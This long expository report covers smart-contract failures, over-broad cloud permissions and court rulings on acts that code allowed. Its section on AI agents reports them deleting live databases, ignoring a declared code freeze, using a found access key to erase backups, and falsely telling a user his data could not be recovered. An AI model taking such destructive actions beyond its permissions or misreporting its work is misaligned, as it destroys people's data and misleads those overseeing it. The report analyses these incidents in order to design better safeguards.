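The repair also caused new losses. Everyone who had held ether before the fork had the same amount on both chains afterward, and both chains accepted the same transactions. If Alice paid 10 ether to Bob on one chain, Bob could copy her signed payment to the other and collect 10 of her coins there too. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) advised people to separate their holdings with a special contract. The Ethereum Classic declaration blames the fork's developers for leaving out protection against such copying, at a cost to exchanges and thousands of users.

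### Parity's shared wallet library

Parity Technologies, an Ethereum software company, offered a multi-signature wallet for people who did not want to lose all their money if one key was stolen. To keep fees down, Parity designed each wallet as a small contract that held the money and passed nearly every request to a shared library, a separate contract with the code for checking signatures and sending payments.

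In July 2017 a thief took about 150,000 ether from wallets using an earlier version of Parity's code, which let anyone run the function that sets a wallet's owners. Parity's fix allowed the function to run only once on each contract. This protected the wallets, because their owners had already run it. But the library was also a contract, and nobody had run the function there.

On 6 November 2017 a user became the library's owner, then called a function that let an owner delete the contract. The user later described the deletion as an accident. According to Parity's post-mortem, the deletion froze about 514,000 ether in 587 wallets. The ether, worth roughly $150 million, was still publicly visible in the wallets, but the code for sending it no longer existed. Each wallet had the library's address written permanently into its code, so Parity could not direct the wallets to a replacement library.

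Parity had also received a warning. In August, a GitHub contributor had recommended that the company run the setup function on the library. Parity treated the change as a convenience and left it for a later update.

The individual parts mostly worked as intended. The setup function ran once, an owner could delete a contract, and the wallets relied on the library. The mistake was in how these parts were combined, which let one stranger disable hundreds of wallets that each required several signatures. An owner who inspected only her own wallet would have seen the right list of signatories and no sign that the wallet's safety depended on another, unclaimed contract.

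As with The DAO, only a change to Ethereum could release the money. In April 2018 a developer at Parity proposed restoring a corrected library at the old address. Ether holders voted on the proposal, again in proportion to their holdings, and about 55% of the vote went against it. The community never adopted the change, and the money is still frozen.

In some ways the Parity loss was easier to reverse. There was no deadline, and nobody else had a claim to the ether, so a repair would have taken nothing from anyone. The 2016 fork, by contrast, took ether from a person who said the code had granted it.

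The lack of a deadline may have worked against the wallet owners. In 2016 the community had a few weeks to act before a thief could withdraw the stolen ether, whereas in 2018 doing nothing only left the wallets frozen. The DAO had also held roughly 15% of all ether, so a large part of the community had money in it or feared the effect of its collapse. The frozen wallets held about 0.5%, so many voters in 2018 had little to gain from a rescue.

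By 2018, people had seen the first fork split the chain in two, and they could expect the next group of victims to cite a second rescue as a precedent. The request was also harder to accept because Parity had written the faulty code, and a foundation closely connected to the company was among those that lost the most.

These explanations fit the facts, but two cases cannot show which factor mattered most. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* traces the idea of Ethereum's "social layer", the people who collectively uphold the network and set its priorities, to the 2016 decision. These people can override a contract's outcome, but no contract specifies in advance when they will. Someone who had read The DAO's terms in May 2016 would not have expected the rescue that followed, and after seeing it might have expected another in 2017, when none came.

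### Compound's reward update

Compound is a lending service made of smart contracts. People deposit one currency, borrow another, and receive a token called COMP as a reward. COMP also gives its holders votes on the service's rules. Anyone with enough votes behind them could propose a change to the code, but in 2021 a change took effect only after about two days of notice, three days of voting and a two-day time lock.

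In September 2021 voters approved Proposal 62, which allowed separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers. Each market has a counter that rises as rewards build up, and a depositor's reward is her deposit multiplied by the counter's rise since her last reward. In simplified units, counters start at 1, and a depositor with no earlier record should also start at 1. The new code set that starting value only if the market's counter was greater than 1, when the condition should have been "greater than or equal to 1".

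| Market's counter | Depositor's starting value in the code | Correct reward per unit deposited | Reward paid per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 (should be 1) | 0 | 1.0 |

The second row covers markets that had never paid rewards. Some depositors in those markets could now claim very large amounts of COMP, although the service owed them nothing. Deposits were safe because the error affected only the stock of reward tokens.

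The problem was noticed within hours of the update, at the end of September. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, wrote that nobody could switch off the distribution and that any change would have to go through the seven-day process. He put the largest possible loss at about 280,000 COMP, or some $80 million. But anyone could call a separate function that topped up the faulty contract from a reserve. On 3 October someone called it, adding about 202,000 COMP while the repair was still pending. In all, the error exposed about 490,000 COMP, worth roughly $150 million.

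Leshner asked recipients to return 90% of the tokens and keep the rest as a reward. He threatened to report them to the US tax authorities if they refused, but later apologised for the threat. Some recipients returned tokens and others kept them. The corrected code took effect in October, more than a week after the faulty version.

Compound's delay was meant to protect users by giving people time to find mistakes in a change before it took effect. Proposal 62 went through the full process, but no voter noticed that its code was missing an equals sign. The same delay then held up the repair, even though the error was already known.

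A designer can let a few keyholders stop a function at once while leaving changes to a slower vote. Compound's keyholders could already pause new borrowing this way, but not reward claims. If they could have paused claims too, they could have limited the loss to what was claimed in the first few hours. They could also have withheld rewards that the service did owe, but only until voters overruled them, which is a much smaller power than rewriting the contract.

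### Tornado Cash

The code of The DAO, the Parity library and Compound was faulty from the day it went live. Tornado Cash, by contrast, is in danger because it relies on mathematics that its developers had reason to trust when they wrote the code.

Tornado Cash hides the link between the sender and receiver of a payment. A user deposits a fixed amount along with a hash of a secret number. Later she withdraws the same amount to a fresh account by submitting a zero-knowledge proof that shows she knows the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. The contract verifies the proof and checks that nobody has already withdrawn that deposit. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the contracts, so that nobody could seize the deposits or be forced to.

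The proofs rely on an elliptic curve called BN254. Certain calculations on the curve are easy to do but were assumed to be practically impossible to reverse. On 6 December 2026 researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that the curve "should now be treated as insecure". White, who keeps a running record of cryptocurrency failures, reports that Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time. Two other privacy services that use the curve, Railgun and Privacy Pools, held about $87 million and $9 million. The Foundation says that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are unaffected.

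It is uncertain how practical an attack would be. White points out that the researchers explained neither the weakness nor the cost of exploiting it, so outsiders cannot check the warning. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that today's computers are enough for an attack, so the danger does not depend on future quantum machines. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Foundation, wrote of a "material chance" that someone could drain Tornado Cash with one forged proof, for far less than the hundreds of millions it holds. The attack could still be expensive, and Drake had "well-resourced adversaries" in mind. He nevertheless advised people to assume that the curve was broken.

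These doubts make little difference to a user who can withdraw, because even a 1% chance of losing everything is a good reason to pay a transaction fee and leave. The Foundation told users to withdraw over the coming weeks and not to panic or rush. Each user has to make this correction separately, and it cannot help anyone who doesn't hear about it.

A forged proof would pass the contract's check. The contract could not look up whether the person withdrawing had ever made a deposit, because its purpose is to hide the link between deposits and withdrawals.

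The same secrecy would complicate a rescue like the one in 2016. The DAO's recovery contract could pay the right people because the ledger listed who held DAO tokens. Suppose ten people have each put one ether into a Tornado Cash pool and six have withdrawn. The ledger shows the ten deposits and six withdrawals, but not which four people are still owed money. A fork could freeze the pool, but it could not refund the remaining depositors from the ledger alone.

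### Failures without a denominator

Incident reports are written after a loss or a threatened one, so they cover rules that failed and leave out those that worked. They don't show how often contracts fail. Four serious failures would be alarming among 400 contracts but reassuring among four million. Even Tornado Cash's withdrawal check had worked for years before the Foundation had to warn depositors to leave.

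Successful corrections are also harder to find than failed ones. White's entry for 3 December 2026 concerns Hydration, a blockchain lending service from which an attacker took about $2.23 million by forging a price update. The operators paused the network and offered the attacker 10% to return the rest. If they had paused it before the theft, the event might have attracted no attention, and a count of published cases would have omitted a successful override.

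The accounts also come from people with something at stake. Parity described its own mistake, Leshner was defending a service he had founded, and nobody confirmed that the open letter about The DAO came from the attacker. Anyone can check the transfers on a public ledger, but the evidence for what the developers intended, or why they delayed a repair, is largely their own statements.

The four cases also cannot show that people would have done better by approving each payment. That comparison would have to include failures of human approval, such as the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, where authorised staff signed the harmful transaction.

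The reports are more useful as evidence of how a loss grows after a rule fails. In three of the cases, anyone could trigger the faulty function, and the people who understood the problem could not quickly switch it off. A company running an AI agent can usually revoke the agent's permissions within minutes, so it should rarely have to wait as Compound's users did. But an agent working at machine speed can make many payments or delete many files in those minutes.

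## Incident reports: access permissions broader than intended

Access policies are usually easier to correct than smart contracts, because an administrator can change them at any time. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and a policy that allows too much produces no error message, because the software finds a matching permission and grants the request. In 2019 an outsider used overly broad permissions to copy the records of about 106 million people from Capital One, a US bank. Microsoft published a link to share some AI models, but the link also gave access to 38 terabytes of private files. More recently, AI agents have deleted live databases using access that nobody had limited to what the task required.

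### Capital One's firewall role

Capital One kept credit card applications in storage folders rented from AWS. It also ran a web application firewall, a program that filters internet traffic before it reaches a website. The firewall had permissions through its own role, an identity that software uses in place of a person's account.

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), a misconfigured firewall let outside commands reach and run on a server. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, used this to obtain credentials for a role. With them she could list more than 700 folders, which the role did not normally do, and copy data from those the role had permission to read.

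The firewall had let an outsider in, but the storage service worked correctly, since it received valid credentials and requests that the role's permissions covered. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) accordingly treats the copying as a kind of fraud, in which Thompson implicitly presented her commands as coming from a user with permission to send them.

The court papers do not include the role's policy or a description of the storage access the firewall needed. Suppose, for illustration, that it needed only to save its logs.

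| Request made with the role's credentials | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Save a log file | allow | allow |
| List every folder | allow | refuse |
| Copy a folder of card applications | allow | refuse |

Under the narrow policy, a thief with the same credentials could not read an application. After the theft, Security Magazine accepted that the firewall might have needed to list folder names but asked why it needed to download customers' private information.

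Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief information security officer, gave a partial answer in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden. He blamed the firewall error and added that Capital One had set permissions that were "likely broader than intended" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Amazon Web Services finds no ‘significant issues’ at other companies*). AWS had an obvious interest in blaming its customer. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren put some of the blame on Amazon and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, arguing that Amazon's competitors had dealt with this kind of attack years earlier (Wyden's Senate office, *Wyden and Warren to FTC*). Their argument addresses how a thief could get the credentials but doesn't explain why a firewall's credentials gave access to credit card applications.

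Capital One estimates that the theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the data came from applications made between 2005 and early 2019, and included names, addresses, dates of birth and self-reported incomes. The thief also obtained about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. The harm could have been worse, because the bank had encrypted or replaced some of the most sensitive fields. In January 2021, the bank identified about 4,700 more people whose Social Security numbers were in the files. According to the bank, the government believes it recovered the data and has no evidence that anyone used the data for fraud.

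Capital One was one of many victims. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025) states that Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30. She downloaded data where the credentials permitted it, so tighter permissions may have protected some of the organisations whose data she did not steal, although the court does not say how many of them she tried. She also used some customers' credentials to create new servers and mine cryptocurrency at their expense. Limiting which files a role could read would not have prevented this, because creating a server requires a different permission. The court put the total damage at $40 million or more.

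### What the regulator found

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), the bank was preparing to move its computing to the cloud in about 2015 but had no effective process for assessing the risks. After the move, it lacked adequate network security controls, protection against data loss and procedures for handling alerts.

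The OCC also found that internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses and did not report effectively on those they found. When the auditors did raise certain concerns, the board failed to hold managers to account. In announcing the fine, the OCC (2020) said the bank had been slow to correct its deficiencies but gave it credit for notifying customers and for its repair work. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings.

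The order does not mention the firewall's role, so it makes no official finding that excess permissions caused the loss. The evidence that they did is Schmidt's letter and the complaint's account of what the role could read.

A tighter rule would probably have stopped the copying, and the bank's logs contained some of the information needed to write one. They showed that the role opened one of the stolen files only once between January and July 2019, on the day of the theft. An administrator who had checked earlier in that period would have seen no use of that file. Lack of use is imperfect evidence, since a program may need a file only once a year or in an emergency, but an administrator could reasonably consider removing a firewall's access to card applications it never reads.

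Programs in the system read files constantly, so people could not practically have approved every request. They could have reviewed unusual ones, such as a firewall listing hundreds of folders over an anonymous connection. The OCC criticized how the bank handled alerts, which suggests that such review was feasible, but its order does not specify whether any alert concerned Thompson. Capital One learned of the theft from a stranger's email nearly four months after it happened.

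### Microsoft's sharing link

Microsoft's AI researchers wanted to let the public download image-recognition models, so they put a link in a GitHub repository. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed string that grants access to storage on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The token's creator chooses what storage it covers, what its holder can do there and when it expires. Anyone with the link then has that access without logging in.

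The security company Wiz found the link in June 2023. Its report, *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, shows how far the link's permissions exceeded their purpose.

| | What the task needed | What the link granted |
|---|---|---|
| Files | the published models | the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data |
| Actions | reading | full control, including overwriting and deleting |
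| Expiry | while the models were on offer | October 2051 |

The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Because the access included permission to overwrite files, an attacker could also have replaced the models with harmful versions, which other researchers would then have downloaded from a source they trusted.

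Microsoft (2023) attributes the exposure to an "overly-permissive" token and says that neither Azure Storage nor the SAS feature had a vulnerability. It also says the link exposed no customer data. Wiz agrees that the token did what its settings allowed but is more critical of the feature. A user creates this kind of token on their own computer and Azure keeps no record of it, so an administrator inspecting the account would have seen private storage and no sign of a public link. An administrator who did learn of the token could cancel it only by replacing the account's key, which also disabled every other token signed with that key.

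The researchers published the link in July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, the day after it expired, someone extended it by 30 years, to 6 October 2051. The original time limit had therefore worked, since it brought someone back to the link with a chance to reconsider it. Neither company reports whether that person checked what else the link gave access to.

Microsoft's own scanner also detected the link, but the company says the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. It does not say whether a person or a program marked it. Microsoft has since corrected the fault and extended a related scan of public code to cover tokens with excessive permissions or lifetimes.

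A rule limiting public links to reading one folder would have protected the private files. A limit on duration alone is harder to get right. Microsoft recommends that tokens last an hour or less, which suits a program that can request a new one but would make a public download link useless. Wiz suggests keeping anything meant for outsiders in a separate storage account, so that a link with excessive scope exposes nothing private. Approval by a colleague might also have worked, but only if the colleague had seen the scope and permissions in plain terms, because a long web address looks much the same whether it opens one file or the whole account.

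Microsoft invalidated the token two days after Wiz's report and concluded that the exposure had not put customers at risk. Neither company says whether anyone else had used the link before the token was invalidated.

### Kiro and its operator's permissions

In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reports that the agent determined it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a service customers use to examine their cloud costs.

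Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. Changes like these normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers had not required it. One senior employee called the outages from such tools small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon publicly rejected the paper's explanation. It attributed the interruption to "misconfigured access controls", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said that the interruption affected only one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting.

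The two accounts are largely compatible. In both, engineers used Kiro with a role that allowed more than it should have, but the accounts differ on which of these facts was the cause. A person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, as Amazon says, but an engineer fixing a fault by hand might have chosen a less drastic repair. Amazon told the newspaper it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures that would let outsiders compare the rates.

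A rule denying the role permission to delete live environments would have stopped this deletion, whoever attempted it. But engineers sometimes need to rebuild an environment, so the rule would have got in their way unless the agent had its own identity with narrower permissions. A human check might also have worked, and Amazon evidently thought so, since its safeguards after the incident included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Neither account explains what happened to Kiro's usual request for authorisation. The engineer may have switched it off, or may have approved a change without understanding that it involved a deletion. In the second case, prompting the same engineer again would have helped little.

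The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving a different Amazon coding tool. Amazon told the paper that the disruption had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and in its public reply called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

The argument resurfaced in March 2026 over four high-severity incidents in one week on Amazon's shopping website. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting to discuss them. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI and that AI had not caused it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) traces a crash to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. Narrowing the agent's permissions would do little to prevent that kind of error if an engineer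 with broad permissions follows the advice.

### An instruction is not a permission

Some users have tried to restrain an agent by telling it what not to do. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything. The agent deleted his production database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him he could not recover the data, but he restored it with Replit's rollback feature.

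Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. A tighter rule of this kind would have prevented the loss, because an agent with credentials only for a development database cannot delete the live one, however badly it misreads its instructions. Lemkin's freeze had depended entirely on the agent's compliance. He had, in effect, already refused the permission that a runtime prompt would have requested, but no mechanism applied his refusal to the agent's commands.

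The safety researcher in Yan's example had the same problem with her instruction to confirm before acting. The model chooses its next action based on the instruction together with other text, such as the emails it has read and its own earlier output. It may misinterpret the instruction, give it too little weight or lose track of it in a long task. If the agent then sends a deletion request, the mail service checks only whether the agent's credentials allow deletion.

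An enforced permission operates outside the model. If the researcher had given the agent credentials for reading mail but not deleting it, the service would have refused its first request to delete a message. But the agent then couldn't have tidied the inbox, if that was what she wanted. To allow only the deletions she approved, she would have needed a program between the agent and the mail service that held each one until she approved it. Yan built a proxy like this, which receives an agent's requests and forwards them, blocks them or asks the user, depending on the user's rule. The agent cannot skip this step if all its access to the mailbox goes through the proxy, but it can if it can also open the mailbox in a web browser.

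The researcher's order to stop had the same weakness. Revoking the agent's credentials would have ended the deletions even if the model ignored her, but it would not have restored the deleted messages.

Asking a person for approval before the first deletion could well have saved the inbox, since the researcher objected as soon as she saw what was happening. Yan does not say how many messages she lost or why the agent carried on. In Lemkin's case, much of the public evidence comes from his own posts, which include the agent's explanations of its behaviour. Those explanations are weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can give a plausible explanation without a reliable record of why it acted. The agent was also wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

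### Deletions in 2026

Similar reports continued through 2026. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April the coding agent Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as PocketOS, a start-up. According to Smith, the agent was carrying out a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to delete the production database, and the backups were also lost.

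If Smith's description is right, limiting the agent's own account would not have been enough, because the agent also gained the permissions of a key it could read. Whoever issued that key had decided what it could delete, perhaps long before anyone considered running an agent with access to it. The loss would have been prevented if the key had been unable to delete databases or had been stored where the agent could not read it. An approval prompt that named the production database would have given a person a fair chance to stop the deletion, but one that showed only a technical command might not have. The reports do not establish whether the agent asked anyone for approval.

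In July, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian report whose title quotes the agent's admission of blame. He presents the loss as a lesson in the dangers of unlimited permissions.

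Here a rule such as "the agent may erase test databases" would have helped only if something other than the agent determined which databases were for testing. If the test and live databases had separate credentials, the live database would have rejected the request, but with shared credentials the rule would have depended on the same mistaken belief that led to the deletion. Human approval has a similar weakness. If the agent asks "May I reset the test database?", a sensible person says yes. The prompt would need to take the database's name from the system rather than from the agent, so that the person could see the error.

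These deletions happen so fast that a person has little time to intervene once they begin. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that the coding agent Claude Code destroyed his work. At a steady rate, that is about 466 files a second, so a user who stopped the agent after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,600. Approving each file separately would also be impractical. Human review would have been useful only before the command that started the deletion ran.

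Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a production team that reportedly gave an agent access to the server holding a finished television season. The agent wiped it, destroying months of work. Limiting the agent to reading the footage and saving new versions elsewhere would have protected the original edit, if the agent's job allowed it.

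Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells products for controlling agents, so it has a commercial reason to publicise agents' failures. As with the smart contract reports, we also can't calculate a failure rate from the number of failures alone.

The reports also differ in how much data the victims could recover. Lemkin got his data back, the developer in July recovered some of it, and PocketOS's agent deleted the backups along with the database. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) treats both recovery and limiting what agents can do as tasks for businesses. Permissions also affect recovery. A policy writer does not need to predict why an agent might go wrong to prevent its credentials, and any key it might find, from deleting backups. This restriction also interferes with little ordinary work, since few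 tasks require an agent to erase the only remaining copy of the data.

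## Court rulings on acts that the code allowed

No court ruled on the claim that The DAO's code had granted its attacker the ether. Later defendants have made similar arguments to judges and juries, with mixed results, partly because the weight of the code's permission depends on the type of case. Courts seldom decide in general terms whether a program's permission makes an act lawful. They decide whether someone made a false statement in a fraud case, whether a mistake undoes the bargain in a contract case, and whether the defendant was entitled to the access in a computer-crime case.

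### The Mango Markets trades

Mango Markets was a trading platform run by smart contracts. Its users could trade perpetual futures on the platform's own token, MNGO. These futures gain or lose value with the token's price and have no end date. Users could also borrow other currencies, secured only by the current value of their positions on the platform.

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts on Mango Markets and took opposite positions, so that one would gain if MNGO rose and the other if it fell. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*, he bought large quantities of MNGO on three other trading platforms, which drove up the price, and borrowed against the first position. He then sold MNGO on the same platforms, the price fell, and he borrowed against the second.

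| Price of MNGO | Account betting on a rise | Account betting on a fall | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 | $9,000 gain | $9,000 loss | $0 |
| $0.50 | $500 loss | $500 gain | $0 |

At $10 the first account can borrow against a gain of $9,000. When the price drops, the gain disappears, but the borrowed money has already left the platform. The two positions together are never worth anything. Eisenberg took about $110 million, nearly everything on the platform. Four days later he wrote on Twitter that his "highly profitable trading strategy" had consisted of legal actions on an open market.

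The software lent against the market value of the collateral, as its developers had intended. That rule was wrong because one trader could move the market price for a few minutes, which made it an unreliable measure of what a loan was worth.

In 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication). In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud.

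A US federal crime must normally be tried where an essential part of it happened, and Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. According to *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case*, by the law firm Venable, prosecutors relied on two links to the New York district. A contractor for one of the other exchanges had staff in Manhattan who helped identify the manipulation, and a Mango investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw tokens. The judge held that neither was an essential part of the crimes. Venable notes that judges rarely overturn a jury's verdict over venue, partly because prosecutors need only show that the venue was more likely right than not.

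Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the victim's decision, and the judge found no evidence of one. Mango had no terms of service, no ban on manipulation and, in his view, no requirement that a borrower repay. Prosecutors argued that Eisenberg had implied his collateral was genuinely valuable when he pressed "borrow". The judge answered that the platform had measured the collateral's actual value itself, and that the button could as easily have read "access collateral".

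Prosecutors have appealed, and the latest reported step is their brief of 22 December 2025, covered in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They argue that "borrow" ordinarily conveys an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide used the word in that sense, since borrowers had to pay interest and keep an account's "Health Ratio" above zero until they repaid. They add that fraud law has never required a written contract, and that Mango's code was no different in kind from the software banks use to approve loans. People controlled the code and could pause it, as they did after the trades.

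The prosecutors' strongest argument rests on the user guide. If it said what they report, the finding that Mango set no conditions on borrowing is hard to accept, unless a software guide does not count as a statement of users' obligations. But a promise to repay would not by itself make Eisenberg's collateral fake. Prosecutors would still have to show that he never meant to keep the promise. They may also have to win on venue, because Venable reports that the judge found it wrong for the wire fraud charge too.

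### Why the ruling is narrower than "code is law"

The ruling is a victory for people who think that anything a blockchain program allows is permissible, but it does not adopt their view. The judge found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO to obtain the loans. The judge vacated two convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district, and the law firm WilmerHale points out that another district could charge the same conduct. When the judge ruled, the Justice Department still had to decide whether to pursue the two charges again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

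WilmerHale also distinguishes Eisenberg's conduct on Mango from his purchases on three other platforms. A platform's functions can help define what its users may expect of one another, so they are relevant to whether one user deceived another. Mango's functions were irrelevant to his purchases on the other platforms, which the court judged by their effect on the wider market. Someone who bought MNGO there at the inflated price may never have used Mango, and Mango's code could not have counted as that buyer's consent.

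Eisenberg's acquittal depended on Mango's lack of written terms. If Mango had kept the same code but had terms requiring each borrower to confirm that nobody had manipulated the price of the collateral, Eisenberg would have had to make a false statement to get the money. The DAO was in a similar position even though it had written terms, because they ruled out any obligation beyond the code.

Courts have also been narrowing fraud law in cases without smart contracts. WilmerHale compares Eisenberg's case with that of Mark Johnson, a bank's former head of currency trading. Johnson's desk bought pounds ahead of a client's large order, and the price the client paid reached its high for the day. Prosecutors said Johnson had implicitly represented that the bank would not push the price up on purpose. An appeals court threw out the conviction after the Supreme Court held in 2023 that wire fraud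 covers only traditional kinds of property, which do not include a right to information about a deal. The two cases suggest that judges have become wary of fraud charges built on implied statements, whether a person or a smart contract receives them.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal applied the law of mistake to trades made by software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used a program to place orders on it at prices copied from other markets. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program, which stopped placing new orders. With few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that some borrowers had too little collateral and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

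That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program was selling ether. Maxime Boonen, who wrote most of the program, had included a fallback price for when there was too little market data to calculate one. The fallback was about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the going rate. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin instead of about 12.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on the exchange's terms, which described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine answered that the contracts were void because the buyers had been mistaken. Under the law of unilateral mistake, one party has to be wrong about a term of the contract, and the other has to know it. (A more flexible version of the doctrine can apply where the other party only ought to have known, if it also behaved unconscionably.)

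A trading program has no knowledge in this sense, so the majority examined the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the program until the trade. It did so because both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that they always gave the same output for the same input. It asked whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price. The judges accepted that he had been preparing for an abnormal market and not planning to exploit an error. They also held that the buyers' mistake was of the wrong kind, because the orders plainly stated the price and the buyers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. B2C2 won by four judges to one.

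Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Mance would have let the reversal stand. He and the majority disagreed about the point in time from which to judge the trades. The majority's approach protects a firm that wrote its rule honestly, even if the result is absurd, and lets traders rely on completed deals. Mance's approach lets a court apply the judgement a person watching the trades would have used, but makes it somewhat less certain which trades are final.

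The majority's method is harder to extend to an AI agent. Boonen had chosen the figure of 10 bitcoin, so a court could ask him why. If an agent built on a language model quotes an absurd price, perhaps no person chose it, and the people who deployed the agent may never have thought about that price.

### Open and closed gates

A related problem arises in access control when someone uses a valid permission for a forbidden purpose. The US Supreme Court considered such a case in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, accepted about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. His login was valid and the database returned the record, but his department allowed searches only for police work.

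Prosecutors charged Van Buren under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It covers people who enter a computer without authorisation and people who exceed their authorisation by using their access to obtain information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". Much of the argument concerned the word "so". The government took it to mean "in those circumstances", which would cover a search made in return for a bribe. The majority took it to refer to the method already mentioned in the definition, using a computer that one is authorised to use. Van Buren was entitled to obtain licence plate records through that computer, so his reason did not matter.

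The Court ruled for him by six votes to three and described the inquiry as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it. The majority warned that, under the government's reading, an employee who sent a private email from a work computer could be committing a federal crime. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that entitlement ordinarily depends on purpose. For example, a parking valet may drive a customer's car to a parking space but may not take it for a joyride.

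In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether limits written in a contract or policy also count.

| What the person does | Software | Written rule | Exceeds authorised access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets around a block to open a closed folder | refuses | closed to this person | yes |
| Searches an open database for a bribe | allows | open, but only for work | no |
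| Opens a folder that the handbook says is off limits | allows | closed to this person | undecided |

An excess permission also falls in the third row. An administrator who grants too much access and relies on a handbook to forbid its use cannot be sure that this law will treat the folder as closed. The decision in the second row concerned only one statute, and an employer can still dismiss someone for a search that the statute does not punish.

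### Evidence from outside the code

None of the code in these cases recorded the purposes for which people were allowed to use it. The judges had to look for that information elsewhere or decide that the law did not require it, and they did so inconsistently. The Singapore court relied on an exchange's terms and a programmer's account of his reasons. The New York judge looked for terms, found none, and gave little weight to the everyday meaning of "borrow". In *Van Buren*, a clear written policy limited the purposes of use, but the majority held that this limit was irrelevant to the charge.

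Some of this unevenness is defensible. A civil court that fills a gap in a contract decides which party bears a loss, but a criminal court that infers an unwritten promise from someone's use of a button may send that person to prison for breaking it. The vagueness of a word like "borrow" therefore tends to help a defendant more in a criminal trial than in a civil one.

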